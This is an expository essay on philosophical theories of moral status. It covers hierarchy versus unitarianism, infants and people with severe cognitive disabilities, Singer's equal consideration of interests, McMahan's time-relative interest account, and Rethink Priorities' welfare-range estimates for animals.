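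This reply depends on a wide gap between adults and animals. There probably is one if the relevant capacity is moral reasoning, but perhaps not if it is memory or social understanding. But children cross the gap as they grow up, so a child with a score of 60 would have a status of only 0.6. The reply therefore keeps adults equal to one another but not to children. It also doesn't answer Arneson's question about height, because it gives no reason why status stops rising at 70.

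### Practical realism

Kagan has two answers to the problem of normal variation. The first is that the differences between ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we may be justified in ignoring them. Kagan is largely satisfied with this answer, but not everyone should be, because small differences can decide close cases. If the logician's status is 1 and her neighbour's is 0.98, a doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the logician unless the neighbour's pain is more than about 2% worse.

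For those who want a firmer kind of equality, Kagan proposes practical realism, the view that we should evaluate moral rules by how well they would suit people as they are, with limited knowledge and imperfect motives. He is neutral about which moral theory we should use to evaluate the rules, though rule consequentialism is one candidate.

Kagan's practical realism leads him to expect only about four to six levels of status, since people would make too many mistakes with a finer scale. Ordinarily, people would assign animals to levels by species or broader biological group. He offers the following grouping as an illustration and stresses that he doesn't know enough about animals to defend the details.

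| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Persons | Ordinary adult humans |
| Animals closest to being persons | Dolphins, whales, squid, great apes |
| Highly intelligent animals | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Midlevel animals | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower animals | Other birds, fish, reptiles |
| Animals with the least developed capacities | Insects, spiders |

The rules would make exceptions for individuals that are clearly very different from others of their kind. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to write poetry and talk about its plans for next summer, people should give it the same status as themselves. Ordinary adults don't differ this obviously from one another, so they would all have the same status.

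Practical realism handles arbitrary boundaries better than Rawls does. A voting age of 18 is not objectionably arbitrary, because elections need some age limit and nobody can test every teenager's judgement. If moral rules need boundaries for similar reasons, it is no great objection that they could have been slightly different. But the objection in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* would still apply to boundaries that make a large difference to beings just above and below them.

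Kagan admits that practical realism could lead to a different number of levels. If people are worse at judging animals than he thinks, the best rules might have only two levels, one for persons and one for all animals. They might even have a single level, which would be a practical argument for unitarianism. He thinks both possibilities are too pessimistic about what people can know.

More seriously, Kagan's equality seems to depend on human ignorance. If a cheap scanner could measure everyone's mental capacities perfectly, nobody would misjudge the logician or her neighbour, and the main reason for putting them on the same level would disappear. Kagan accepts that people with better judgement could use more levels, though he thinks that even two or three times as many would leave ordinary adults on the same level.

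A practical realist could also argue that people who rank human beings usually have something to gain from the ranking. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* cites Aristotle's defence of slavery, which claimed that some people lacked foresight and the capacity for significant deliberation, and so needed masters. Later defenders of slavery invoked racial differences without evidence. People would still be tempted to misuse a scanner's results, so a rule against ranking adults might still be best. This is a better defence of equality than ignorance alone, but it also depends on human failings rather than on anything about the people who are supposed to be equal.

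Arneson considers a similar strategy, which treats equality as a useful guide because people are poor and biased judges of one another's rationality. He doubts that this captures what most people believe. He thinks his own right to live as he chooses should count for as much as anyone's, even though nobody disputes that he is less intelligent than many others. The law also promises equal protection to people with severe dementia, though there is little doubt that their abilities are reduced.

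Lovering raises another objection to Warren's practical defence of full moral status that seems to apply here. Having moral status means counting in one's own right, so a person's status cannot come from the benefits that people get by recognising it. Kagan could answer with his example of a rule against harming the innocent. A rule consequentialist accepts this rule because of its general effects, but can still say that someone who breaks it wrongs the victim.

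Whether practical realism secures real equality depends on what moral status is. If the best rules determine a being's status, the logician and her neighbour really are equals, because there is no deeper ranking. If capacities themselves determine status, the rules only require people to treat the two as though they were equal. Kagan needs status to depend on the rules, but his general argument for hierarchy is persuasive mainly because it makes status seem to depend on what a being is like. It is therefore hard to see his solution as providing more than equal treatment.

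### Status above the human level

If people rank above dogs because they have greater mental capacities, a being whose capacities greatly exceeded ours might rank above us, even though the phrase "full moral status" suggests that nothing could have more. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* considers this possibility for "post-humans", people with radically enhanced abilities.

Kagan accepts this implication of his view and says that we might have to add a few levels if we ever met such beings. His solution to the problem of normal variation would not give us equal status with them. On his view, people share a level partly because the differences between them are small and hard to judge, but the difference between us and a vastly superior mind could be large and obvious.

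Allen Buchanan's threshold view supports the opposite answer. He bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and responding to reasons. Ordinary adults already have this capacity, so an enhanced human would not have higher status even if she were much better at it. The view is less secure if her reasons are too complicated for any ordinary adult to follow, because she might then be able to hold us accountable when we could not do the same to her. Buchanan could reply that a patient can question a surgeon without understanding all of surgery, and that a simplified explanation would be enough.

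We might naturally worry about how superior beings would treat us. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from one person even if it then killed five sheep. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* suggests that, by the same reasoning, superior beings might think it acceptable to sacrifice many of us to save one of themselves. They might also think it acceptable to experiment on us or eat us.

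Higher status alone would not entitle superior beings to sacrifice us as we sacrifice sheep. Perhaps we may sacrifice sheep because they lack a right that protects every being with enough self-awareness, not merely because they rank below us. If so, superior beings would still have to respect that right in us. A philosopher could therefore combine a threshold for certain rights with a scalar view of how much a being's other interests count. On a purely scalar view, we would have no protection against being outweighed by a being far enough above us.

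The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks these dangers give us good reason not to create such beings. Ingmar Persson replies that Agar is biased towards ordinary humans, and that we would have no moral objection if the superior beings sacrificed us only when morality allowed it. Agar answers that justice gives priority to the worst off, and that ordinary humans would probably be the worst off in a world with both groups. His answer can hold even if superior beings have a higher status than we do, as long as their status is not so high that it cancels our priority.

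We might also be unsure whether a superior being would have a higher status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human or a post-human. If the post-human has a higher status, it would be wrong to save the human. If they are equals, it seems that the rescuer may save either. She therefore seems to avoid any risk of acting wrongly by saving the post-human. But many of the liberals McMahan describes think that equals should have equal chances of survival. If they are right and the two are equals, the rescuer wrongs the human by not tossing a coin.

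Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, raises similar questions about superhuman AI, which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds humans in every morally relevant respect and vastly exceeds them in at least one. (If it exceeds them in its capacity for pleasure, even a unitarian may have to favour it, because it has more welfare at stake.) He imagines a system capable of achievements and relationships that we could understand no better than a sea turtle understands cryptocurrency, and asks whether people should save it before themselves in an emergency, or give up their right to equal political representation. He leaves this open, along with the possibility that humans have already crossed the final threshold of moral status, in which case the system would be their peer.

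Schwitzgebel points out that people seem to exceed every other animal in emotional life, in rationality and in what they can achieve, so nobody has had to decide which of these matters most. An AI system could have some of these traits without the others. If it was conscious and reasoned far better than any human but had no good or bad feelings, it would rank above us under some theories, be our equal under others, and not count as a person under still others.

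## Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

If mental capacities determine moral status, some human beings might have lower status than most adults. A newborn cannot make plans or think about her own life, and a few people have such severe cognitive disabilities that they will never be able to. Yet most people believe these human beings matter morally as much as anyone else, and far more than a pig.

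The debate about disability concerns a small group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes them as people whose disabilities, present from birth or early infancy, limit or prevent the development of capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning about how to act. People with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have these capacities, and few philosophers deny that they have full moral status. People with dementia once had them, which raises separate questions. The article does not assume that any particular person belongs to the group, because tests can easily miss abilities in someone who doesn't speak.

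### The argument from species overlap

The argument from species overlap has two premises:

1. A being's moral status depends only on its own mental capacities.
2. Some human beings have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals.
3. Therefore, some human beings have no higher moral status than some animals.

Many writers call this the argument from marginal cases. Some philosophers object to that older name because it implies that babies and disabled people are exceptions whose status needs special justification.

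Kittay questions the second premise, arguing that we have no reason to assume anyone has a disability this severe. McMahan replies that the brain develops gradually, so if its development stops early enough, the person will lack the capacities in question. In any case, newborn babies make the premise true. Philosophers turn to disability mainly because a baby will normally develop further, and they want to know whether anything besides this potential separates human beings from animals with similar minds.

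The argument is valid, but people disagree about what to do with it. Some use it to raise the status of animals. The philosopher James Rachels held that if certain characteristics make it wrong to treat a human in some way, it is also wrong to treat an animal with those characteristics that way. For example, researchers may not enrol people who cannot consent in potentially harmful studies unless the people are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives agree. Rachels's principle suggests that a chimpanzee who understands as much as these people do deserves similar protection. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer compares the bias towards our own species to the biases behind racism and sexism.

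The same reasoning can lower the status of human beings. If an animal's lack of some capacity makes it permissible to experiment on the animal, it seems permissible to experiment on a human being who also lacks it. McMahan notes that Rachels drew this inference too, though less explicitly. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* sets out three options: treat these human beings as people have traditionally treated animals, treat the animals as people have traditionally treated these human beings, or change how we treat both until we treat them alike. He favours the third, and later wrote that beliefs about animals need the larger revision. For example, we might keep our beliefs about causing pain to people with severe disabilities and change our beliefs about causing pain to animals.

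McMahan does not think we can give animals and humans with similar mental capacities the same moral status only by raising the status of animals. Babies with anencephaly lack cerebral hemispheres and can never be conscious. If killing such a baby is seriously wrong, he argues, then killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness must be seriously wrong too, which he finds unacceptable. But this example gives no reason to lower the status of a disabled person who can feel pain and enjoy company.

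Other philosophers reject the first premise because they find the conclusion unacceptable. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas say we are more confident that all human beings are equal, and superior to other animals, than we are in any argument against this. That confidence seems partly justified, since it would plainly be terrible to perform a painful experiment on a woman who could not understand it. It is much less certain that the experiment would be less terrible if the subject were a chimpanzee who suffered as much and understood as little. A unitarian can agree that the experiment on the woman would be terrible without holding that it would be worse than the one on the chimpanzee.

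### Three ways to keep full status

Hierarchists who want to keep both judgements can appeal to what a human being could become, her species, or what she could have been. The table shows which human beings each appeal covers.

| Human being | What she could become | Her species | What she could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy newborn | Protected | Protected | Protected only if this includes what she still could become |
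| A woman severely disabled by an injury before birth | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A woman severely disabled by a genetic condition | Not protected | Protected | Protected only if she could have had different genes |
| A baby with anencephaly | Not protected | Protected | Disputed |

### Potential

A healthy newborn will probably learn to talk, plan and reason, whereas a piglet will not. If the potential to acquire these capacities gives a being full moral status, newborns have that status, but people who have lost this potential or never had it do not. The account therefore excludes the disabled people whose moral status philosophers most often need it to explain.

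Another problem is that the potential to qualify for a right doesn't usually give someone that right. A girl of 12 will be able to vote in six years, but that gives her no right to vote today. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this objection famous. A defender can answer that potential still matters, perhaps because a baby who dies loses the life she would have had. This may explain why her death is bad, but not why her earache today should matter more than an animal's equal pain.

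Potential is also hard to define. In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog that make it grow new brain tissue. Its abilities increase every month, and after several years it can reason about its life. The dog would then seem to have had the potential for reason. Its potential depends on outside help, but a baby also needs years of feeding, conversation and teaching, so McMahan concludes that the difference between internal and external potential is one of degree.

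Matthew Liao proposes a broader account, in which having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for full moral status. A woman whose brain was injured before birth still has that basis, even though she no longer has the potential to become a moral agent. But almost every human embryo has it too, and so would have the same status as an adult. Anyone who accepted this and wanted to defend abortion would have to rely on a woman's right to stop supporting the embryo with her body. Liao would also have to say which genomes contain the basis for moral agency, which is hardest for people whose disabilities have genetic causes.

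### Membership of a cognitively sophisticated species

If moral status depends on species, every human being has it, including babies with anencephaly. On one version of this view, an individual has full moral status if it belongs to a species whose normal members can reason. Carl Cohen, who defended medical research on animals, wrote that people who cannot perform the moral functions natural to human beings remain in the moral community because "the issue is one of kind". The view need not favour humans as such, since a dolphin with a severe cognitive disability would also have full status if dolphins were normally rational.

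The main objection is that it is unclear why other individuals' abilities should affect how much someone counts. McMahan tests the idea with the doctrine of original sin. In his example, human beings are sinful by nature and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God creates one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If people deserve whatever suits the nature of their kind, she deserves Hell too. Most people would say that a just God would judge her as she actually is. Cohen could reply that belonging to a kind can only improve an individual's position, but he would need to explain why it can never worsen that position.

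McMahan raises a similar problem with an example in which scientists give some chimpanzees mental capacities like those of a ten-year-old child. Their offspring inherit these capacities, and the enhanced chimpanzees breed with ordinary ones and eventually outnumber them. He uses the case against the view that an individual is badly off if its life falls far below what the normal capacities of its species make possible. On that view, ordinary chimpanzees would become badly off once the enhanced ones set the norm, even if their own lives had not changed, a conclusion McMahan calls absurd.

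The case also counts against the species view of moral status. Suppose that a species' norm is whatever most of its members can do, and that the share of chimpanzees who are enhanced rises from 49% to 51% in a year. An unenhanced chimpanzee would then gain full moral status because of births in other families. If the enhanced chimpanzees later died of a disease, the unenhanced chimpanzee would lose that status.

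Someone might reply that the enhanced chimpanzees are a new species. McMahan answers that if a large inherited improvement creates a new species, an equally large inherited impairment should create one too. People with severe heritable disabilities would then not be human, and the species view would no longer protect them.

Lloyd imagines that gene editing splits humanity into two groups, A and B, whose members can have children only within their own group. On a common definition, they are now two species. By coincidence, every A child in the next generation has a severe cognitive disability, as do a few B children. If moral status depends on what is typical of one's species, the disabled A children have a lower status than the B children with the same disability.

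Many defenders of the species view would deny that a species' norm depends on how many of its members meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for them, reason would still be the human norm even if most humans lost the ability to reason. This deals with both cases, since neither births nor mutations change the norm. But a norm that could hold even if no one met it is even further removed from the individual, and we would need to know what makes it the norm and why it matters morally.

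Another version relies on kinship. Thomas Scanlon, a contractualist, suggests that being "of human born" gives other humans a strong reason to treat someone as one of them. McMahan doubts this because sharing a species is a purely biological relation, like sharing a race, rather than a personal tie. His earlier point about Martians also applies, since kinship gives Martians no reason of their own to treat a disabled human as an equal.

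Philosophers such as Cora Diamond reject the search for a property that qualifies a being for moral consideration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that learning what a human being is includes learning that human beings have names and that we do not eat them, even when they are dead. Mulhall adds that someone who cannot share fully in human life has suffered a misfortune that could befall any human being. This view describes very well how decent people respond to one another. It works less well as an answer to someone who asks whether a chimpanzee with a similar mind deserves less, because she is questioning that difference in our responses. It also leaves unclear who counts as a human being, since people who share the concept disagree about whether it includes early embryos.

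### Kagan's modal personhood

Kagan looks for a property of the individual that affects moral status. Like McMahan, he reserves the word "person" for self-aware, minimally rational beings, and he calls someone a modal person if she is not a person but could have been one. A woman whose brain was injured before birth could have been a person without the injury, while a dog could have been one only if the world had been very different. Kagan thinks that being a modal person raises the status of a being that already counts morally, and raises it more the closer the being came to personhood. He treats potential separately, so babies get additional status from what they are likely to become.

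McMahan argues that the proposal protects fewer people than it seems to. He believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so something that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have been one of us. He also thinks that most severe cognitive disabilities originate before consciousness begins. If so, few people with these disabilities could have been persons, and no baby with anencephaly could have been one. McMahan admits that this argument depends on a disputed theory of what we are.

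Genetic conditions raise a problem even without that theory. Suppose that two babies lack cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident of development and the other because of her genes. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, points out that if nobody could have had different genes, only the first baby could have been a person, so only the first has the higher status. It is hard to believe that two babies in the same condition differ so much in moral status. According to Lloyd, Kagan is now inclined to think that people could have been born with different genes. That would bring the babies' statuses closer together, but we should not have to settle whether it is true before deciding how much a child matters.

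Kagan's original definition also excludes anyone who can still become a person. McMahan finds this arbitrary, since a possibility that is still open seems at least as important as one that has been lost. But if modal persons include potential persons, a fetus late in pregnancy is closer to personhood than an adult with a severe cognitive disability, and its interests might count for more than hers. That result would be unwelcome to most people who hoped modal personhood would protect her.

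Even when we know that someone could have been a person, we can ask why that should affect her moral status. DeGrazia compares her to an American football player who narrowly misses a kick. His fans may regret the miss more because he came so close, but his team gets no points for a kick that could have gone in. Likewise, we may regret that someone did not develop as she could have without thinking that this possibility gives her a higher status.

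Luck may provide a better explanation. Jonathan Surovell, who defends a similar view, writes that "disability but not species membership is a matter of luck". On this view, it would be unfair for someone to lose her equality with others through an accident before birth. Lloyd replies by comparing two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but she has no stronger claim to help. Lloyd also imagines a dog, Romulus, born with the mental capacities of an ordinary human adult through a genetic fluke. Kagan would give Romulus a high status. On Kagan's view, then, luck can raise a being's status but not greatly lower it, and the appeal to fairness doesn't explain the difference.

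Lloyd suspects that near misses seem important because of how they feel. If Bill Gates handed out $100 bills at your office while you were out buying coffee, you would probably be more upset than if he had never come. Someone who felt no regret would be no worse off for having come so close. If Lloyd is right, how close a lost possibility was does not matter in itself.

Kagan recognises that he owes an explanation. In *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, the philosopher A. J. Roberts quotes Kagan's hope of going "beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition" and doubts that he can. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* is more sympathetic and answers several objections, but it raises others that it presents as harder to answer.

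### Lloyd's dilemma and Kagan's reply

Lloyd thinks these difficulties are part of a general dilemma for anyone who ranks human beings above animals. If moral status depends on what an individual can do, some people with severe cognitive disabilities have a much lower status than other people. If it depends on an individual's species or on what they could have been, these people may keep a high status, but it is hard to see why such remote facts should matter so much.

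To show what a lower status would mean, Lloyd considers taking organs from one person without consent to save several others. Most people think doing this to one person with a severe cognitive disability, to save others with similar disabilities, is at least as wrong as doing it to one ordinary adult to save other ordinary adults. A hierarchist who bases rights on actual capacities has to disagree. McMahan's own theory of when killing is wrong leads to a similar conclusion, which he considers an acceptable drawback.

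Kagan tries to limit the difference without removing it. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he concedes that people with such severe disabilities would have a lower status than other people, though a higher one than animals with similar minds. He expects most readers to find this hard to accept at first, but argues that we should accept it on reflection because the alternatives, including unitarianism, seem even less plausible.

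Both sides of the dilemma still apply to Kagan's view, as some invented figures show. Suppose an ordinary adult has a status of 1 and a dog has 0.4. A woman with capacities similar to the dog's would also have 0.4, but modal personhood raises her to 0.8. If she and an ordinary adult are in equal pain, a doctor with one dose of painkiller should, under his view, give it to the other adult. The woman gets it only if her pain is more than 1.25 times as bad. Most people reject this remaining gap of 0.2. Her lead of 0.4 over the dog rests entirely on something that might have happened but did not. Kagan's practical realism does not close the gap between her and the other adult, because the difference in their capacities is too large and obvious for people to overlook.

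Lloyd's own solution is to give up the hierarchy. If being able to feel is enough for equal status, the woman's pain counts exactly as much as anyone's, and no fact about her species or her past is needed to make up for what she cannot do. Unitarians still have to accept some uncomfortable results. If sentience or agency is necessary for moral standing, a baby with anencephaly has none. And if an ordinary adult usually has more welfare to lose from illness or death, a unitarian who maximises welfare will often help that adult before a woman with a severe cognitive disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this view offers little comfort to defenders of human equality. It is still considerably better than a view on which the woman's pain counts for less when it is just as bad.

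### The objection to the comparison itself

Some disability scholars object to how philosophers conduct this debate. Licia Carlson and Kittay find comparisons between disabled people and animals unnecessary and offensive. Kittay and Sophia Wong also argue that philosophers cannot avoid causing harm by saying they are discussing an imaginary category, because readers will inevitably apply their words to real people. McMahan apologised for the pain his 1996 article would cause to relatives of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

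Comparisons with animals can also misdescribe people's lives. Relatives, friends and professionals report that the more time they spend with someone who at first seemed unable to respond, the more they learn about her interests, moods and wishes. She may have clear preferences about food, clothes and company that a brief assessment would miss. A philosopher who says she has "the mind of a dog" is making a factual claim, usually without evidence, and ignoring much of what she shares with other people.

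These are good reasons to be careful about language and very cautious about applying the argument to any particular person, but the theoretical question remains. If a philosopher says that only self-aware beings have a right to life, her view implies that babies and some disabled people lack that right, even if she mentions only animals and fetuses. Critics have to discuss this implication to show that it is unacceptable. Newborn babies would raise the same question even if no adult had a severe cognitive disability.

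The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests presuming, in practice, that every human being has full moral status, and perhaps never allowing evidence to overturn that presumption. People often underestimate those with cognitive disabilities, and wrongly denying someone full status would be a terrible mistake. The presumption may also help to make itself true, because a disabled child may develop abilities she otherwise would not have if people talk to her, touch her and respond to her expressions as they would with any other child.

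This is excellent guidance for doctors and carers, but, like practical realism, it makes a person's protection depend partly on human ignorance. If a disabled woman's pain would matter just as much after a completely reliable test showed that she had no self-awareness, her moral status must rest on something other than that ignorance.

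## Counting welfare alone

Unitarians hold that a disabled woman's pain counts as much as equal pain in anyone else. Peter Singer extends this reasoning to every being that can feel.

### Equal consideration of interests

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which McMahan quotes in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, is that we should give "equal weight in our moral deliberations to the like interests" of everyone our actions affect.

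Singer argues from human equality to the equality of animals. Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, begins with the movements for black and women's liberation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All human beings are moral equals, although they differ in intelligence, strength and talent.
2. So their equality cannot consist in having equal abilities. It is a requirement to give their like interests equal weight.
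3. This requirement does not depend on anyone's abilities, so it covers every being with interests.
4. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
5. Therefore, an animal's suffering counts as much as a human being's equal suffering.

The second step makes human equality more secure. Someone who opposes racism only because she thinks all races have the same average intelligence would have to reconsider if a study found a difference. On Singer's view, no such study could matter, because a low test score doesn't make anyone's interests less important.

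A hierarchist will probably reject the third step. She can say the requirement holds only among beings above some threshold, but she then has to justify the threshold, which Rawls, Carter and Kagan all found difficult.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan questions whether equal suffering matters equally no matter who suffers. He describes individuals with such limited minds that our reason not to make them suffer is plausibly weaker than our reason not to make a person suffer equally. Most animals fall somewhere between these individuals and persons, so he asks whether their suffering has intermediate importance. A unitarian can reply that it is hard to imagine a being with almost no mind suffering as much as a person with a kidney stone. If we imagine milder suffering instead, equal consideration already gives it less weight.

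Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. Singer points out that a slap that a horse barely feels would hurt a baby badly, so slapping the baby that hard is worse. School does a girl a great deal of good, but a calf would gain nothing from it.

### Why death is usually worse for a person

Capacities make the greatest difference to what is at stake when someone dies. Many people object to factory farming but think it is acceptable to kill animals that have lived well. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, calls this view humane omnivorism. The view allows farmers to take most of an animal's life. Beef cattle can live 30 years or more but usually die at about three, and pigs can live about 15 years but usually die at about six months. A unitarian who accepts humane omnivorism has to show that a cow loses much less by dying than a person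 does.

Part of the explanation is that cows have shorter and simpler lives. McMahan adds a second part, which he calls the time-relative interest account. On this account, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on two things:

- How large the good will be when it comes.
- How strongly the being is now connected, mainly psychologically, to itself at that later time.

Someone is connected to her future self if, for example, she will remember what she is doing now or carry out a plan she is making. A medical student who dies loses the career she has been working towards. McMahan thinks a cow lives mostly in the present, so it has little connection to its future self.

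Suppose a woman would have lived for another 40 years, each worth 10 units of welfare, and a cow for another 25 years, each worth 3. The woman loses 400 units and the cow loses 75, so her loss is about five times as large. If the average strength of the connection is 0.8 for the woman and 0.1 for the cow, the discounted losses are 320 and 7.5, and hers is about 43 times as large. The woman and the cow have equal status in both calculations. If both burned themselves today and felt the same pain, neither pain would be discounted.

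The discount helps explain some common beliefs about death. If only the amount of lost life mattered, death would be worst immediately after one began to exist. If we begin to exist at conception, death would then be worse for a newly formed embryo than for a 20-year-old, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan can explain this by saying that the embryo has no psychological connection to the adult it might have become. But newborns have very weak connections to their futures too, so his account implies that a newborn loses less by dying than a 20-year-old does, and many parents would deny that.

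The size of the discount also depends on facts about animals. Some may pursue long projects even if they can't picture the future as people do. A bird that spends two weeks building a nest seems to be working towards something. If it is, McMahan's account should discount its future less.

### Objections to the discount

McMahan considers an animal that will soon die painlessly unless treated. The treatment causes a few days of moderate suffering, followed by five neutral years and then ten very happy ones. Suppose the suffering amounts to 20 units, the happiness to 200, and the animal's connection to itself in the happy years has a strength of 0.05. The happiness then counts for only 10 units, so it is better to let the animal die.

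The result is stranger if we reverse the order, so that the treatment gives the animal a few days of moderate happiness, then five neutral years, then some weeks of intense suffering. With the same figures, the account favours saving the animal, although it will experience ten times as much suffering as happiness.

Elizabeth Harman rejects McMahan's account in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011). She describes a sick horse called Tommy. Without surgery, he will live comfortably for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer much less severely for two weeks and then have 15 healthy years. Harman thinks the surgery is clearly better for Tommy, but that McMahan's account implies he shouldn't have it, because the account discounts the distant suffering.

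McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whatever happens, and will then have a strong interest in not suffering. The account discounts Tommy's present interest in his future, but it still counts the interests he will have later.

This is a good answer about Tommy, but it does not fully deal with the animal whose treatment leads to intense suffering, because that animal will have no later interests if it dies now. McMahan thinks he can avoid or soften this implication by adding a view about the morality of causing individuals to exist. That seems promising, because if an animal is hardly connected to its future self, saving it so that it can suffer is rather like creating a new animal to suffer, which is plainly wrong.

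### Whether one animal can replace another

If saving an animal is like creating a new one, perhaps creating a new animal can make up for killing an existing one. In 1896, the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without that demand there would be no pigs. *Taking Life* (Singer, 2011) calls this the replaceability argument. It implies that killing an animal painlessly is no loss if an equally happy animal takes its place.

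The argument works if we should maximise total welfare, including that of beings we could create. Singer calls this the total view. The argument fails on what he calls the prior existence view, which counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

The prior existence view also has a serious problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a woman who will have a child with a significant disability if she conceives now, but can have a different child without the disability if she waits three months. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now would not harm her child, who would have a life worth living and could not have existed otherwise. To explain why she should wait, we seem to need to count the welfare of a child who may never exist.

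Singer suggests that self-aware beings are not replaceable because they want to go on living. He compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. Creating a new person and satisfying her wishes therefore does not make up for frustrating someone else's wish to live. Killing an animal that has no preferences about its future frustrates no such wish, so the animal remains replaceable.

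Singer acknowledges a serious objection to the ledger. Nobody satisfies every preference, so the ledger leaves even a very happy life slightly in debit, which implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

### Equal weight and unequal rights

Some philosophers who accept equal consideration still think that killing a person wrongs her in a way that killing a fish does not wrong the fish. In *Response*, part of a 1991 exchange with a critic, DeGrazia argued that equal consideration does not imply equal moral status. He could not believe that there was as much moral reason to save a trout from a sinking lifeboat as to save a person. He thought the difference lay mainly in the importance of life, to a lesser extent in that of freedom, and not in other interests.

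DeGrazia used "moral status" broadly, so a difference in how much beings lose by dying could count as a difference in status. He accepted that comparing the interests at stake could lead to the same judgement.

*Moral Status*, which DeGrazia later wrote with Millum, considers rights as well as stakes. It allows us to trade one being's interests against another's unless rights forbid it. Suppose an injection causes 10 units of pain and produces a drug that spares someone else 30. A researcher could give the injection to an animal without rights but could not force it on a woman who refused. The pain counts as 10 units in both cases, since the woman's right restricts what the researcher may do but does not give her pain more weight.

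### What gives a being a larger capacity for welfare

How much a person and an animal have at stake depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | What might give a person a larger capacity than a hen |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | More intense pleasures and pains |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | Stronger, more numerous or more complex desires |
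| Objective-list theories | Goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, usually along with pleasure | Access to goods that hens cannot have |

Most hedonists think that cognitive complexity matters only if it makes feelings more intense or longer-lasting. John Stuart Mill also thought that some pleasures were of higher quality and so contributed more to welfare. He therefore held that it was better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig.

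On a desire theory, the comparison depends on how we count desires. People want more complicated things than bees do, but a bee in a meadow might want to visit each of a thousand flowers. Parfit's example of an addict suggests that just adding up satisfied desires is a mistake. Someone who wants a drug every few minutes and always gets it satisfies many desires without having a very good life. We might instead give the most weight to considered desires about how one's life should go. Autonomy then matters, because only a being that can reflect on its life has such desires.

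On objective-list theories, all three factors bear directly on welfare. Knowledge requires some cognitive complexity, many philosophers include autonomy on the list, and friendship requires a relationship. A frog is probably incapable of wisdom, and an octopus that lives by itself may be incapable of friendship.

On these theories, autonomy and friendship are parts of welfare, but they don't make its other parts count for more. A lawyer caged for a year loses her career, her friends and her freedom to run her own life. A hen loses less, even if it hates the cage just as much. A unitarian can therefore accept much of what attracts people to hierarchy without counting the same capacity twice.

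Counting welfare alone has an uncomfortable consequence for people too. If friendship makes life much better, a hermit loses less by dying than a sociable man of the same age. A unitarian who wants to save the most welfare should rescue the sociable man over the hermit, even though she thinks they have the same moral status.

### The Moral Weight Project

Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate animals' welfare ranges relative to ours. Its Moral Weight Project assumes utilitarianism, hedonism and unitarianism. It also assumes valence symmetry, meaning that an equally intense pleasure and pain affect welfare by the same amount.

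Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings are for. Feelings might help an animal recognize that something is good or bad, compare options, or learn. The researchers then chose over 100 traits that could be evidence of these functions. One is reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing something that used to bring a reward and switches to something else. Others include parental care and a concept of oneself.

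They searched the scientific literature for these traits in 11 farmed species and combined the results using several models. They then adjusted the figures for the probability that each species is sentient, and for the possibility that some animals have more experience than we do in the same amount of time. Here are four of the results, with a human welfare range set at 1:

| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
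|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The median for chickens compares how intense a chicken's and a person's experiences can be at one time, so it does not mean that a person is worth three chickens. To compare whole lives, we also have to consider how long they last. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an animal has a welfare range of 0.5 and lives for 10 years, while a person lives for 80. The person's lifetime capacity for welfare is then 16 times the animal's.

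Rethink Priorities shows how someone might use such figures by supposing that a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a person's. If the person's welfare can vary from −50 to 50, the chicken's can vary from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage might be halfway to her worst possible state, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free barn might be at −1.25. Moving one hen from a cage to a barn for a year would therefore gain 1.25 units. A year of good human health is worth 50 units, the same as moving 40 hens for a year.

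This calculation assumes that both ranges are symmetrical around zero. If chickens can suffer much more than they can enjoy, with a range from −9 to 1, the same change gains 2.25 units per hen, so 23 hens are enough.

### How far to trust the estimates

Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and says nobody should be very confident in them. They are so uncertain that a shrimp's welfare range could be anywhere from zero to larger than a person's. The researchers also give bees a higher median than salmon, a result they find implausible.

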